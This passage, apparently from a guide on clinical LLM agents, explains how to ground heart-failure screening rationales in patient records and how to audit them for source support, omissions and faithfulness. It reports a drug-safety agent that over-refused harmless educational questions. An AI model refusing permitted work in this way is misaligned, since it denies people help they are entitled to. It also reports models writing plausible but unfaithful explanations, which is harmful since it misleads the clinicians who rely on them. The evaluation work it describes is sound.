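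The clinic can check whether clinicians use their authority to overrule the score by comparing their decisions with later test results. Suppose the clinician overrules two flags in a week, and echo scans later show that 17 of the referred patients did not have heart failure. If the clinician also favored referring those patients before seeing the score, the records may have been misleading, or the clinician may need more training. If the clinician's first judgment was "do not refer" in 12 of those cases, the score changed the clinician's mind, and the clinic needs to change how it presents the score.

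## Tying the rationale to the patient's record

A clinician can check a rationale quickly only if it is grounded, meaning that every claim is supported by a passage in the record that the clinician can open. To produce such a rationale, software first finds the relevant passages, extracts the facts with their locations and dates, and calculates any clinical formulas with fixed code. The second agent then writes the rationale using only those facts, cites a source for each claim, and makes no claim where evidence is missing.

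### A rationale without sources

Take the 71-year-old woman with heart failure again. She scores 74, and her record contains 140 notes. Without grounding, the second agent might write this:

"She has atrial fibrillation and is breathless at rest. An ultrasound scan in May showed her heart pumping weakly. Her NT-proBNP is raised at 940 ng/L. Her kidney function is slightly reduced, with an eGFR of 59. Her doctor doubled her water tablets because of suspected heart failure."

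Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm, and eGFR is an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood. Compared with her record, the claims look like this:

| Claim | What the record contains | Error |
|---|---|---|
| She has atrial fibrillation | One episode after an operation in 2021 and none on later monitoring, but the diagnosis is still on her problem list | Out of date |
| She is breathless at rest | "Denies breathlessness at rest. Breathless on hills." | Lost negation |
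| A scan in May showed her heart pumping weakly | No scan | Fabrication |
| Her NT-proBNP is 940 ng/L | The same figure, in a laboratory result | None |
| Her eGFR is 59 | A creatinine level that gives an eGFR of 44 | Wrong calculation |
| Her doctor doubled the tablets because of suspected heart failure | "Dose doubled for blood pressure" | Invented reason |
| No claim | A heart attack in 2019 and swollen ankles this September | Omission |

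Only one of the six claims is right, and the clinician would have to search 140 notes to find that out.

### Finding the passages

Software can look up laboratory results and prescriptions exactly because they are stored in database fields. Most of the record is harder to search. According to *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, about 80% of the data in health records is free text, and the facts needed for a summary are scattered over many documents.

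A common method is to split the notes into short passages and convert each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software converts a query, such as "swollen legs", in the same way and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. This gives the second agent material about this patient, which leaves fewer gaps for it to fill with what is usually true of patients like her.

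If the search misses a note, no later step can recover it. The search may miss a note in which a nurse wrote "puffy feet", or a letter that exists only as a scanned image. Suppose the important facts are in five notes and the search has a 90% chance of finding each one independently. The chance of finding all five is 59% (0.9^5). A single query for "heart failure" would do worse, because nobody has diagnosed the woman with it. The clinic needs a separate query for each sign and risk factor, and more queries for other explanations, such as lung disease.

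In an August 2026 preprint, Bodanki and colleagues evaluated Epic IP Insights, a generative tool inside the record system of seven hospitals. According to a blog post about the preprint, Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the tool wrote 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters and used an average of only 5.8% of the available notes.

The figure alone doesn't justify the blog's charge of cherry-picking, because many notes repeat one another and a good search should skip most of them. The charge depends on whether the unused notes contained anything important. Still, the selection matters a great deal. At 5.8%, the tool would use about eight of the woman's 140 notes, and if it favored recent ones, it would miss the hospital letter about her heart attack.

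The researchers also ran an automated detector on 671 of the summaries. It flagged 11.79% of the claims as hallucinations, or about seven per summary. The detector had agreed with physicians on 96.95% of claims, but that comparison covered only five summaries, so the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower. When the tool summarized the same patient twice, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. A clinic should therefore store the exact rationale the clinician read, because the agent may never produce it again.

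The invented clinic could also skip the search. It needs only 50 rationales a week, so a model could read every note in turn, about 7,000 notes if the woman's record is typical. This takes more computing but removes the risk that the search misses a note. The model can still overlook a line in a note it reads.

### Extracting facts with their place and date

An extracting component then turns the passages into a table with one fact per row. Each row holds the exact words, the document, the author, the date of the event and the date of the note. It also records whether the fact is present, absent or only suspected, and whether it concerns the patient or a relative. Ordinary software checks that the quoted words appear in the named document. The invented scan fails this check because there is no scan report to quote.

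A rationale that drops a negation can pass the same check. The family doctor's note contains the words "breathlessness at rest", but they come directly after "denies". The component should therefore quote whole sentences, and a clinician should test it on sentences with negations. In 2024, MDedge quoted the co-founder of a clinical AI company on summaries that gave "no known drug allergies" for patients who had drug allergies. Models have improved since then, but this is still one of the most dangerous errors a summary can contain.

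Copied text causes a different problem. Clinicians often copy yesterday's note into today's, and *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* names unedited copying as one of the habits that degrade notes. If 30 of the woman's notes mention atrial fibrillation, an agent may treat them as 30 pieces of evidence, even though they all come from one entry in 2021. Software can group identical passages, date the fact from the earliest one, and look for later notes that contradict it, but it will miss reworded copies.

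Dates need particular care. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, 15 surgeons rated summaries from a small language model. Of the 17 lowest ratings for correctness, 14 were for summaries that at first seemed to have errors in the dates after surgery. The accuracy of extraction also varies by type of fact. The Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, cites published F1 scores from about 0.71 to 0.99 for turning record text into standard database fields (CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*). A clinic therefore has to test each type separately, because an average could hide a poor result for the one it needs most.

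Even perfect extraction passes on errors in the record, and a model may not detect them. *Healthcare AI repeats lies*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, tested nine models and found that several accepted falsehoods, such as a fake recommendation added to a real discharge summary. A citation to the record at least lets the clinician see who wrote the line and when.

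### Leaving the arithmetic to code

Language models also get formulas other than EuroSCORE II wrong. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* (Ahn, 2026) describes tests by Goodell and colleagues in which agents either did clinical calculations themselves or called a purpose-built calculator. The calculators reduced wrong answers from 64% to 4.8% for agents built on GPT models and from 88% to 16% for those built on LLaMA models.

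The woman's eGFR shows what can still go wrong. For a woman with a creatinine level above 0.7 mg/dL, the widely used CKD-EPI formula of 2021 is

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.7)^−1.2 × 0.9938^age × 1.012

Her creatinine is 1.3 mg/dL and she is 71, so her eGFR is 44. For a man, the formula uses 0.9 instead of 0.7 and drops the last factor, which gives 59, the figure in the ungrounded rationale. Even correct code would return 59 if an agent passed it the wrong sex, and 59 is plausible enough to go unquestioned. The code should therefore take age, sex and test results directly from the database, and the rationale should show the values it used.

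Someone also has to check the calculator itself. Ahn reports that AgentMD, a system that extracts risk calculators from the medical literature, got the computing logic right 87.6% of the time. At that rate, about one calculator in eight would be faulty, and each would repeat the same error for every patient.

### Writing and citing

The second agent receives the table of facts instead of the whole record, so it can no longer misread a stray line in the record. Any claim without a row in the table is easy to spot.

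An AI agent can still add unsupported interpretations when it connects facts from the record. Words such as "worsening", "because" and "known" are claims that need their own evidence. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes an AI-written summary that attributed an increase in a patient's diabetes medication to "worsening control". The reason in the record was that the patient had tolerated the lower dose, and the next blood-sugar test had not yet taken place. A link to the prescription would have confirmed the increase without exposing the invented reason. The clinic can require two dated observations for any claim of change and a sentence from the record for any claim about someone's reasons.

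Software can confirm that a citation opens a real document, but not that the document supports the claim. Ahn describes an oncology agent by Ferber and colleagues in which 194 of 257 citations (75.5%) matched the agent's claims. If each citation in a rationale independently had a 75.5% chance of being correct, all six citations in a six-citation rationale would be correct only 19% of the time. The agent worked on 20 fictional cancer cases, so the invented clinic might do much better by quoting short lines from a patient's record, but it would need to measure how often the sources in its own rationales support the claims to find out.

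General medical claims in the rationale also need a citation. For example, a patient's record cannot support the claim that poor kidney function can raise NT-proBNP, so the agent has to cite a guideline from a list the clinic has approved.

### Declining when the evidence is missing

The agent should leave out any claim that no row in the table supports. If the missing fact matters, the agent should say that it is missing. It should word this carefully, because "no history of heart attack" and "no heart attack found in the notes searched" mean different things. The first wording is justified if a doctor asked the woman and she said no. If the record doesn't mention a heart attack, only the second is justified, and only if the search worked.

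The agent should omit any claim it cannot support, but it must still pass every flagged patient to the clinician. If it cannot write a rationale at all, it should attach a note that it found too little evidence. Otherwise this second agent becomes another filter, and it would tend to remove patients with short records.

As with disagreements between agents, the screen should show only the gaps that would change the next step, such as a missing echo result.

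### The same patient, with sources

After these steps, the woman's rationale might contain seven claims:

| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
| She had a heart attack in 2019 | Hospital letter, 14 November 2019: "Anterior MI, stented" |
| Both ankles are swollen | Nurse's note, 9 September 2026: "Bilateral ankle oedema" |
| She gets breathless on hills but not at rest | Family doctor, 20 August 2026: "Denies breathlessness at rest. Breathless on hills." |
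| Her NT-proBNP is raised, at 940 ng/L | Laboratory result, 2 September 2026 |
| Her eGFR is 44, and reduced kidney function can itself raise NT-proBNP | Calculated from her creatinine of 2 September 2026, her age and her sex; approved guideline |
| She had one episode of atrial fibrillation in 2021, and later monitoring found none | Cardiology letter, 11 February 2022 |
| No ultrasound scan of her heart found | Search of all scan reports up to October 2026 |

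The rationale now lists the scan as missing instead of as a finding, so the clinician knows what to order. It no longer mentions the doubled tablets, because a dose change for blood pressure is weak evidence about her heart. It includes the heart attack and the swollen ankles because the clinic searched for them by name. At ten seconds per citation, the clinician could check all seven in just over a minute. Doing this for 50 such patients a week would take about an hour.

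This rationale has source support, but it may still lack explanation faithfulness. It also omits that in July the woman started taking amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug that often makes ankles swell. The prescription was in the table of facts, but the second agent did not treat it as relevant. Although every citation is sound, the clinician will read the swelling as stronger evidence of heart failure than it is.

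### More omissions than inventions

The best evidence on such gaps in real care comes from MedAgentBrief, an agent that Stanford researchers built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It drafts the "hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during a patient's stay. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, the agent writes a draft, improves it by going through the notes one at a time, cross-checks the result and adds citations.

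An earlier study, *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025), compared this workflow with a single prompt. For every model tested, the workflow kept more of the key facts and cost more to run.

The pilot ran for ten weeks, from August to October 2025, on one general medicine unit. Each night the agent emailed drafts to the unit's 11 physicians, who could use, edit or ignore them, according to epocrates. The results appeared in *JAMA Network Open* in May 2026. Over 384 discharges, the agent wrote 1,274 summaries, and physicians used its text for 219 of the discharges (57%). They rated 100 summaries:

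| Finding in the 100 rated summaries | Number |
|---|---|
| Omission | 25 |
| Inaccuracy | 20 |
| Hallucination | 2 |
| No potential for harm if used unedited | 88 |
| Likely to cause moderate harm if used unedited | 1 |

No physician reported potential for severe harm. At least 13 of the 25 summaries with an omission must have been rated harmless.

The ratings may be too favorable because physicians rated 40% of the summaries they used but only 7% of those they did not, and they were probably less likely to use the worse ones. If omissions were twice as common in the unused summaries, the omission rate for all discharges would be about 32% instead of 25%. The hallucination rate is also uncertain, since two in 100 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.2% and 7%.

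Other studies mostly find the same order. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes work by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes. The hallucination rate was 1.47% and the omission rate 3.45%. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2025), AI-written discharge narratives for 100 hospital stays at the University of California, San Francisco, contained more omissions and inaccuracies than physicians' narratives, but not more hallucinations. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, clinicians found AI summaries not thorough enough in 45% of cases and had to correct errors in 40%.

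By contrast, the study of hospital courses that named copied text as a problem found that AI-written summaries were at least as complete as the physicians' and needed less editing, but contained more invented statements. A model that writes more will probably leave out less and invent more, so a clinic cannot assume that its agent mainly makes errors of omission.

Part of the imbalance comes from the task. Any summary of 140 notes leaves out nearly everything, and readers disagree about what it should include. A hallucination is an error whatever the summary's length or purpose. A single hallucination can also do more harm than a single omission. Asgari and colleagues judged that 44% of the hallucinations they found could affect a patient's diagnosis or care.

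Even so, the pattern matters when a clinic decides where to focus its effort, because citations make invented details easier to catch but don't help with omissions. They may make omissions harder to notice, since a page full of working links looks complete.

The MedAgentBrief physicians had treated the patients themselves, so they were well placed to notice omissions. The invented clinic's clinician has never met the woman and can't check the rationale against memory. If a quarter of the clinic's 50 weekly rationales left out something relevant, the clinician would notice fewer of those 12 or 13 omissions than the Stanford physicians would have.

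According to epocrates, the agent omitted some events because they happened after it had written its overnight draft, some laboratory and pathology results because they were not in the notes it read, and some details because it did not recognise their importance. The clinic can deal with late events by generating the rationale shortly before the clinician opens the record, and with missing results by giving the agent access to the laboratory database. Unrecognised details, such as the amlodipine, are harder to deal with. A fixed list of items that every heart-failure rationale must address will catch the ones that a cardiologist thought of in advance.

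Stanford University (2026) reports that it kept MedAgentBrief running for another six months and turned it off in April 2026, ahead of the introduction of the record vendor's own tool. The pilot's results do not apply to the replacement, which may read different parts of the record and omit different information.

### Checking a draft against outside facts

A rationale can match the record and still be unsafe, for example if it recommends a drug that regulators have withdrawn. In *Trust but Verify*, Osama, Amjad and colleagues (2026) tested a safety agent for this problem. They wrote 103 multiple-choice questions in which the most plausible answer was a drug that regulators had withdrawn, banned or given their strongest warning. One such drug is rofecoxib, a painkiller that left the market in 2004 because of heart risks.

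In their system, a clinical agent proposes a treatment and another agent extracts the drug's name. A safety agent then searches the web for bans, withdrawals and alerts. If it finds one, it reports the drug to the clinical agent as forbidden, and the clinical agent tries again, up to three times. If no safe option remains, the system declines to answer. All the agents use the same language model.

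The five models chose the unsafe drug in 77% to 97% of the questions when working alone and in 26% to 34% with the safety agent. The study's main measure, the rate of unsafe recommendations, fell from 90–99% to 36–41%, but it seems to count every definite answer as unsafe. GPT-OSS-120B working alone scored 94% on this measure but chose the unsafe drug in only 77% of the questions, and some of its other answers may have been acceptable. The abstract gives the reduction as about 53%, but the averages in the results fall by 58 percentage points, from 96% to 38%.

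This is a large improvement, but the system still let the unsafe drug through in about three out of ten questions. One likely reason is that the safety agent's instructions allow it to answer "safe" when it finds no record of a withdrawal, so a failed search can count as clearance. Another is that between 14% and 26% of calls to the agents did not produce a usable result.

Having the right information is not enough either. The researchers also put a few questions to commercial chatbots that could search the web, and ChatGPT-5.3 recommended a withdrawn drug even though its own search results mentioned the withdrawal. These were isolated examples, and a chatbot that must pick one of four options may be answering an exam question rather than giving clinical advice. They still show why a clinic should check how an agent uses a source as well as whether it found one.

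The most serious limit is that every question had an unsafe drug as its expected answer, so a system that always refused would have got a perfect safety score. Such a test can't detect unnecessary refusals. *MDIA* (2026) reports this problem in another system of medical agents. Its developers had built a drug-safety check for writing tasks such as patient leaflets. When they extended it to every kind of task, the system's overall score fell by 13.8 percentage points in a 50-sample trial, because the model began refusing harmless educational questions that merely mentioned a drug.

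False alarms would matter even more in a clinic, where unsafe drugs are rare. Suppose that two of every 1,000 drugs mentioned in the rationales had been withdrawn, and that a safety agent caught 70% of those but wrongly flagged 5% of the rest. It would raise about 51 alerts, and only one or two would be correct. Osama and colleagues acknowledge that their questions cannot replace a field test. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review from July, found only limited evidence that drug-safety agents improve medication safety in practice.

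For many such checks, a clinic does not need a language model to give the verdict. Once ordinary software has a drug's name, it can look the drug up in a list of those a regulator has withdrawn. The invented clinic could keep a second list of drugs that cause swelling or strain the heart, and compare it with every flagged patient's prescriptions. In the woman's case, that comparison would have added a line about the amlodipine, which her well-cited rationale left out.

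## Auditing the rationales

All seven claims in the woman's rationale have sources, but they may not be the reasons she scored 74. The screening agent gave the score, and the second agent wrote the rationale afterwards from a table of facts, without information about which of them had raised the score. In contrast, the rationale for the man with lung disease gave the real reason for his score of 82, but his record did not support it. The screening agent had treated him as having "known heart failure". An audit therefore has to check separately whether sources support the claims in a rationale and whether those claims are the real reasons for the score.

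Reading a rationale shows only how plausible it is. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* treats plausibility and faithfulness as separate properties, since an explanation can convince a reader without describing how the model reached its answer. To test faithfulness, an auditor has to change the record and see how the score changes.

### Checking each claim against the record

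Source support is easier to audit, and software can do most of the work. The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the rationale into single claims, so that "both ankles are swollen and her NT-proBNP is raised" becomes two. Each claim must keep its negation.
2. Search the whole record for passages that bear on each claim. The cited passage is not enough, because a later note may contradict it.
3. Label each claim as supported by the record, contradicted by it, or absent from it.
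4. Compare the claims in pairs to find any two that cannot both be true.
5. Check separately for omissions.

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) tests software that carries out the first three steps. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, splits a text about a patient into claims and splits the patient's notes into facts. For each claim, a search retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant facts, with the date and type of the note each came from. The same model then labels the claim "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed". "Not supported" includes claims that the record supports only in part. The number of facts retrieved affected accuracy more than any other setting, and accuracy was still rising at 50, the most the researchers' hardware allowed.

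The test of VeriFact used accounts of 100 patients' hospital stays, with one by a clinician and one by the language model for each patient. Three clinicians from a group of 25 labeled each of 13,290 statements, and the majority label became the reference. The labeling took 1,618 hours, or almost two and a half minutes per label. At that speed, one clinician would need about 14 hours to check the 350 claims in a week's rationales at the invented clinic, assuming seven claims per rationale.

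For single claims from the AI-written accounts, clinicians agreed with each other 88.5% of the time, and VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' majority verdict 88.8% of the time. For whole sentences, the figures were 84.7% and 92.7%. Chung and colleagues' suggestion that VeriFact is better at fact-checking than the average clinician rests on a comparison that favors the software, because a majority vote removes many individual mistakes and so is easier to agree with than a single colleague. If every disagreement was two against one, each clinician matched the majority about 94% of the time on single claims and 92% on sentences. Those figures are slightly too high because each clinician's own vote counted towards the majority. VeriFact's figures may also be too high, because they come from the best of many settings tried on the same statements. Overall, VeriFact probably performed about as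 well as one clinician.

High overall agreement can hide poor agreement about errors. In one AI-written account published in full, VeriFact labeled 27 of 30 claims as supported, so a checker that approved everything would have agreed with it on 90% of them. Among claims that at least one clinician labeled "not supported", agreement among clinicians fell to 34.0%. Some fall is inevitable, because this group excludes every claim that all three clinicians approved. But if the percentages count pairs of clinicians who agree, a single dissenter among three gives 33%, so the clinicians were rarely unanimous that a claim lacked support. A clinic should therefore not rely on one person's verdict about a doubtful claim.

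Splitting text into claims can also introduce errors. In one case, a sentence listed several tests and several conditions that they had ruled out, and the model extracted the claim that an ultrasound of the heart had shown no infection around the eye. *FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemini extracted relevant and correct facts from clinical notes, whereas Llama-3 extracted fewer and less consistent ones. Any claim the software drops at this step is never checked, so a person should compare some of the claim lists with the original rationales.

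A clinic can compare possible auditors on existing labeled statements before paying its own clinicians to label claims. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) provides the final set of 13,070 labeled statements, released in August, along with verdicts from Gemma, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models. Its notes come mostly from intensive care at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012, so a good result on them would not show that an auditor works on a family doctor's notes.

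### Finding contradictions

Jang and colleagues used a similar method to obtain the hallucination rates described earlier, but added a check for contradictions. Their judge first checks, from two claims alone, whether both could be true of the same patient during the same hospital stay. If they seem to conflict, it rechecks them with the source document and the full rationale. For example, "nifedipine once daily" and "nifedipine twice daily" are compatible if the dose changed during the stay. Of the 1,265 contradictions found, 145 were between claims that were each faithful to the source, so checking one claim at a time would have missed them.

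A rationale with *n* claims has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of claims. Seven claims make 21 pairs, so the hypothetical clinic's 50 rationales a week contain 1,050 pairs. That is too many for the clinician to check, but software can check them easily.

Auditors need a separate rule for claims that something is missing. The human annotators in this study were told to treat "the note does not mention X" as a claim about the note, which is supported if X is missing. Without such a rule, an auditor might label "No ultrasound scan of her heart found" as absent from the record and wrongly flag one of the most useful lines in the woman's rationale.

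To validate the judge, two of the researchers labeled samples of 150 claims, 100 claims and 100 pairs without seeing its verdicts. They measured agreement with kappa:

| What the judge checked | Kappa between the two annotators | Average kappa between the judge and each annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Claims against a medical reference | 0.407 | 0.552 |
| Claims against the patient's documents | 0.435 | 0.494 |
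| Pairs of claims for contradictions | 0.406 | 0.440 |

The judge agreed with the annotators at least as well as they agreed with each other, but the annotators gave the same label to only 64% of claims in each of the first two samples and 72% of pairs. With that much disagreement among annotators, a judge could meet this standard and still be wrong about many claims.

### Checking for omissions

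Neither of these systems checks for omissions. Grolleau and colleagues published an evaluation method that does, called MedFactEval, with the MedAgentBrief workflow. Clinicians list the key facts that a summary of a patient's stay must contain, and a jury of language models determines whether each one is there. The jury's kappa with the majority vote of seven physicians was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single expert.

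Asking a model whether a text is complete, without giving it such a list, seems to work less well. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a language model and two eye doctors rated answers to patients' questions. The model's kappa with the doctors was 0.79 and 0.75 for accuracy, but only 0.44 and 0.47 for completeness. The doctors also agreed with each other less about completeness. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it makes sense that checking whether a rationale mentions the heart attack is easier than checking whether it leaves anything out.

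Zhang, Lee and colleagues, in *GEMA-Score*, compare an AI-written radiology report with a reference report in both directions. They measure the share of findings in the AI's report that appear in the reference and the share of findings in the reference that appear in the AI's report. An omission lowers only the second share. Their method then combines the two into one number:

combined score = 2 × first share × second share / (first share + second share)

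Suppose a cardiologist lists eight facts that the woman's rationale should contain, including the amlodipine. All seven of the rationale's claims are on the list (100%), but they cover only seven of the eight facts (87.5%). The combined score of 0.93 looks excellent even though the rationale omits the amlodipine, a likely cause of her swollen ankles. The clinic should therefore report the two percentages separately. The cardiologist should also write the list before reading the rationale, because the rationale may influence which facts seem important.

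### What counts as agreement with experts

The same auditor can look good or bad depending on how a study measures agreement. *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine) reports that GPT-4 agreed with at least one expert 83.06% of the time when choosing the better of two summaries or calling a tie. But all the experts agreed with one another only 19.2% of the time. When experts are split between two of the three possible verdicts, a random guess matches at least one of them two-thirds of the time.

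Automated judges do better when the task is clearly defined. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge sorted answers to real patients' questions into four defined categories and agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.852. *Artificial Authority* describes work by Croxford and colleagues in which a language model evaluated a summary of patient records in 22 seconds, while physicians took about ten minutes. The invented clinic can therefore have software check every rationale and have clinicians measure how often the software is wrong.

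### Testing whether the reasons produced the score

To test faithfulness, the clinic copies the patient's record, removes or reverses a finding that the rationale cites, and has the screening agent score the copy. Beforehand, someone writes down how the score should change if the rationale is faithful. For the woman, removing the swollen ankles or the raised NT-proBNP should lower the score noticeably. Removing the atrial fibrillation should change the score little, because the rationale describes it as one episode in 2021 that never came back.

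Suppose that her unaltered record scores between 72 and 76 in five runs, and that the altered copies give these results:

| Change to the copy | Average score in five runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 0 |
| Swollen ankles removed | 73 | −1 |
| Heart attack removed | 70 | −4 |
| NT-proBNP result removed | 69 | −5 |
| NT-proBNP changed from 940 to a normal 60 ng/L | 64 | −10 |
| Atrial fibrillation removed from the problem list | 55 | −19 |

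The NT-proBNP affects the score as the rationale implies, but the ankle findings hardly affect it. An out-of-date entry on the problem list has the largest effect. Every claim in the rationale is true, but a clinician who relied on it would still be wrong about why the software flagged this patient.

She does have heart failure, so the flag was correct. But if someone removed the outdated entry from her problem list, her score would fall to 55 and nobody would open her record. The same entry might add 19 points to a healthy patient's score. The clinic would not discover either problem by checking sources.

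The results can be misleading because scores vary between runs. A one-point change means nothing when the unaltered record's score varies by four. Repeated findings can also mislead. If a family doctor's note also mentions the woman's ankles, removing the nurse's note leaves the agent with the same information, so the ankles will seem not to matter. The clinic has to remove every copy of a finding, including reworded ones.

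If either a raised NT-proBNP or a previous heart attack is enough for a high score, removing only one barely changes the score, and the tester might conclude that the agent uses neither. Removing both at once would lower the score and show that the agent does use them. A similar problem arises when a patient scores 98, because the tester may have to remove several findings before the score changes at all.

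*Ensemble transformer with post-hoc explanations for depression emotion and severity detection* notes that masking words can make a text unlike those a model learned from. The agent's score may then change because the altered record looks odd, not because the finding mattered. Replacing a raised value with a normal one looks more natural than removing it, but may contradict a letter that still describes the value as raised. The two changes also test different things. The agent may treat a missing NT-proBNP result as a sign that no doctor thought the test necessary, whereas a normal result is evidence against heart failure. As a control, the clinic can remove an irrelevant line of similar length, such as a note about a flu vaccination, and see whether that also changes the score.

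### What tests of faithfulness have found

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tests the reasoning of commercial language models on 100 exam-style medical questions. Each model answers a question and explains its reasoning step by step. The researchers then replace one step at a time with the word "redacted" and run the model again. They count a step as causal if removing it changes the answer. They also compare how often removing a step makes a correct answer wrong with how often it makes a wrong answer correct. If the steps help the model answer correctly, the first should happen more often.

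*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that Afolabi and colleagues, who used this design, found that only about 10% of steps were causal and that removing steps improved answers about as often as it harmed them. The review describes this pattern as consistent with models making up explanations after settling on an answer. That is plausible, but a model that still has the question can also work out a missing step again, just as the woman's score can stay the same when one finding is removed. Some answers may also have changed by chance. So the result does not mean that 90% of the reasoning was irrelevant, but it is a strong reason not to assume that the stated steps produced the answer.

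*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (September 2026) comes closer to what a clinic needs. It deletes from the question a medical concept that the model cited, then checks whether the answer changes. It concludes that accuracy, consistency and consensus are all misleading guides to faithfulness. The invented clinic's managers might otherwise take a correct score, the same score in five runs, or agreement between two agents as reassurance that the reasons are sound. The test counts only changed answers. By that rule, the woman's NT-proBNP would seem irrelevant, since reversing it leaves her at 64, still above the clinic's threshold of 60. A clinic with numerical scores should measure how much the score changes.

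Research outside medicine suggests that finding good sources is not enough to make an explanation faithful. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) tested a system that explains decisions about possible money laundering. In tests that removed evidence, the system scored 0.57 for faithfulness with document search alone and 0.76 with an added check of what would change the decision. Even with the check, it often failed to respond properly when important evidence was removed.

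Asking the screening agent what would have changed its score may not reveal the smallest change that would have been enough. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) put this question to models that had made predictions from tables of data. The changes they suggested nearly always altered their predictions, but were much larger than necessary. If the invented clinic's agent replied that the woman would have scored below 60 without her heart attack, swollen ankles, raised NT-proBNP and atrial fibrillation, it would probably be right, but the reply wouldn't show that removing the atrial fibrillation alone would have been enough. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) also distinguishes between describing a patient who would get a different answer and explaining the answer given for this one. A model may be able to do the first but not the second.

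None of these studies tested a workflow in which one agent gives the score and another explains it. The second agent has even less access to the reasons for the score than a model explaining its own answer, so the clinic has no reason to expect better results than these studies found.

### Correcting for the auditor's own errors

An automated auditor makes mistakes, so the share of claims it flags is not the share that are wrong. Zhu and colleagues validated the auditing agent in MedAgentAudit on 400 cases, 20 flagged and 20 cleared for each of ten kinds of failure. Three medical experts judged each case. By majority vote, they found that 48 of the 200 flags (24%) were false alarms and that the agent had missed a failure in six of the 200 cases it cleared (3%).

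Suppose an auditor with the same reliability flags 30% of a clinic's claims. The true error rate is then:

true error rate = flag rate × share of flags that are right + (1 − flag rate) × share of clearances that are wrong

= 0.30 × 0.76 + 0.70 × 0.03 = 0.249, or about 25%

The usual correction for an imperfect test gives a very different answer. It uses sensitivity and specificity, which the study reports as 0.965 and 0.808:

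true error rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.30 + 0.808 − 1) / (0.965 + 0.808 − 1) = 0.14, or 14%

The formula is correct, but these sensitivity and specificity values are not valid inputs. The researchers chose their sample by the auditor's verdicts, so half the cases were flagged. If an auditor flags only 30% of claims, this sample contains too many flagged cases, and therefore too many false alarms, which makes specificity look too low. It also contains too few cleared cases, the only ones that can contain missed errors, so sensitivity looks too high.

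Restoring the right proportions removes the disagreement. Out of 1,000 claims:

| | Really wrong | Really right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 228 | 72 | 300 |
| Cleared | 21 | 679 | 700 |
| Total | 249 | 751 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is now 228/249, or 92%, and specificity is 679/751, or 90%. With these values, the usual correction also gives 25%.

The correct formula therefore depends on how the clinic chose its sample. If it picked claims by the auditor's verdict, it should use the shares of flags and clearances that were right. If it tested the auditor on planted errors and on correct claims, it measured sensitivity and specificity directly and can use the usual formula.

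With 400 cases, chance alone puts the 25% anywhere between roughly 22% and 27%. Applying the figures to another setting adds a larger uncertainty. The share of flags that are right depends on how common errors are, just as a screening test's predictive value depends on prevalence, and it also varies by type of error. For unsupported facts, the failure most relevant to a rationale, the study reports an F1 score of 0.743, which fits 13 correct flags out of 20 and two missed errors among 20 clearances. Two in 20 is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%. Since most claims in a rationale will be cleared, the clinic needs a much larger sample of clearances from its own patients.

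### A sampling plan

An audit is possible only if the clinic keeps what the agents saw and wrote. For every patient, it should store a copy of the record as it stood at scoring, the score, and the versions of the models and instructions. For flagged patients, it should also store everything passed on at the handoff, the rationale exactly as it appeared on the screen, the auditor's verdict on each claim, and the clinician's provisional and final decisions. Without the copy of the record, a later reader could not tell whether the rationale had left out a test result or the result had arrived the next day.

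The invented clinic's auditor checks every rationale. In the first four weeks, that is 200 rationales with about 1,400 claims. Suppose it flags 140 of them. A clinician then checks 100 of the flagged claims and 200 of the cleared ones without seeing the auditor's verdicts:

| Auditor's verdict | All claims | Claims checked | Wrong among those checked | Estimated wrong in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
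| Flagged | 140 | 100 | 80 | 112 |
| Cleared | 1,260 | 200 | 4 | 25 |
| Total | 1,400 | 300 | 84 | 137 |

The estimated error rate is 137 in 1,400, or about 10%, with a plausible range of roughly 8% to 13%. Dividing 84 by 300 would overstate the rate at 28%, because flagged claims make up a much larger share of the sample than of the rationales. The plan takes about 12 hours at the speed of the VeriFact clinicians. After launch, the clinic could check 60 claims a month, which takes about two and a half hours, and return to 300 after any change to a model or its instructions.

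The 200 cleared claims should come from as many different rationales as possible, since one misread note can cause several errors in the same rationale. The clinic should oversample claims where errors are likely or harmful. These include claims with a negation, a date, or words such as "because" and "worsening", and claims from the rationales of patients who score close to 60, who have short records, or whose flag the clinician overruled. As with the sample of unflagged patients, the clinic has to weight the results to allow for this oversampling. A second clinician should check about 60 of the 300 claims, because the VeriFact study found so little agreement about unsupported ones.

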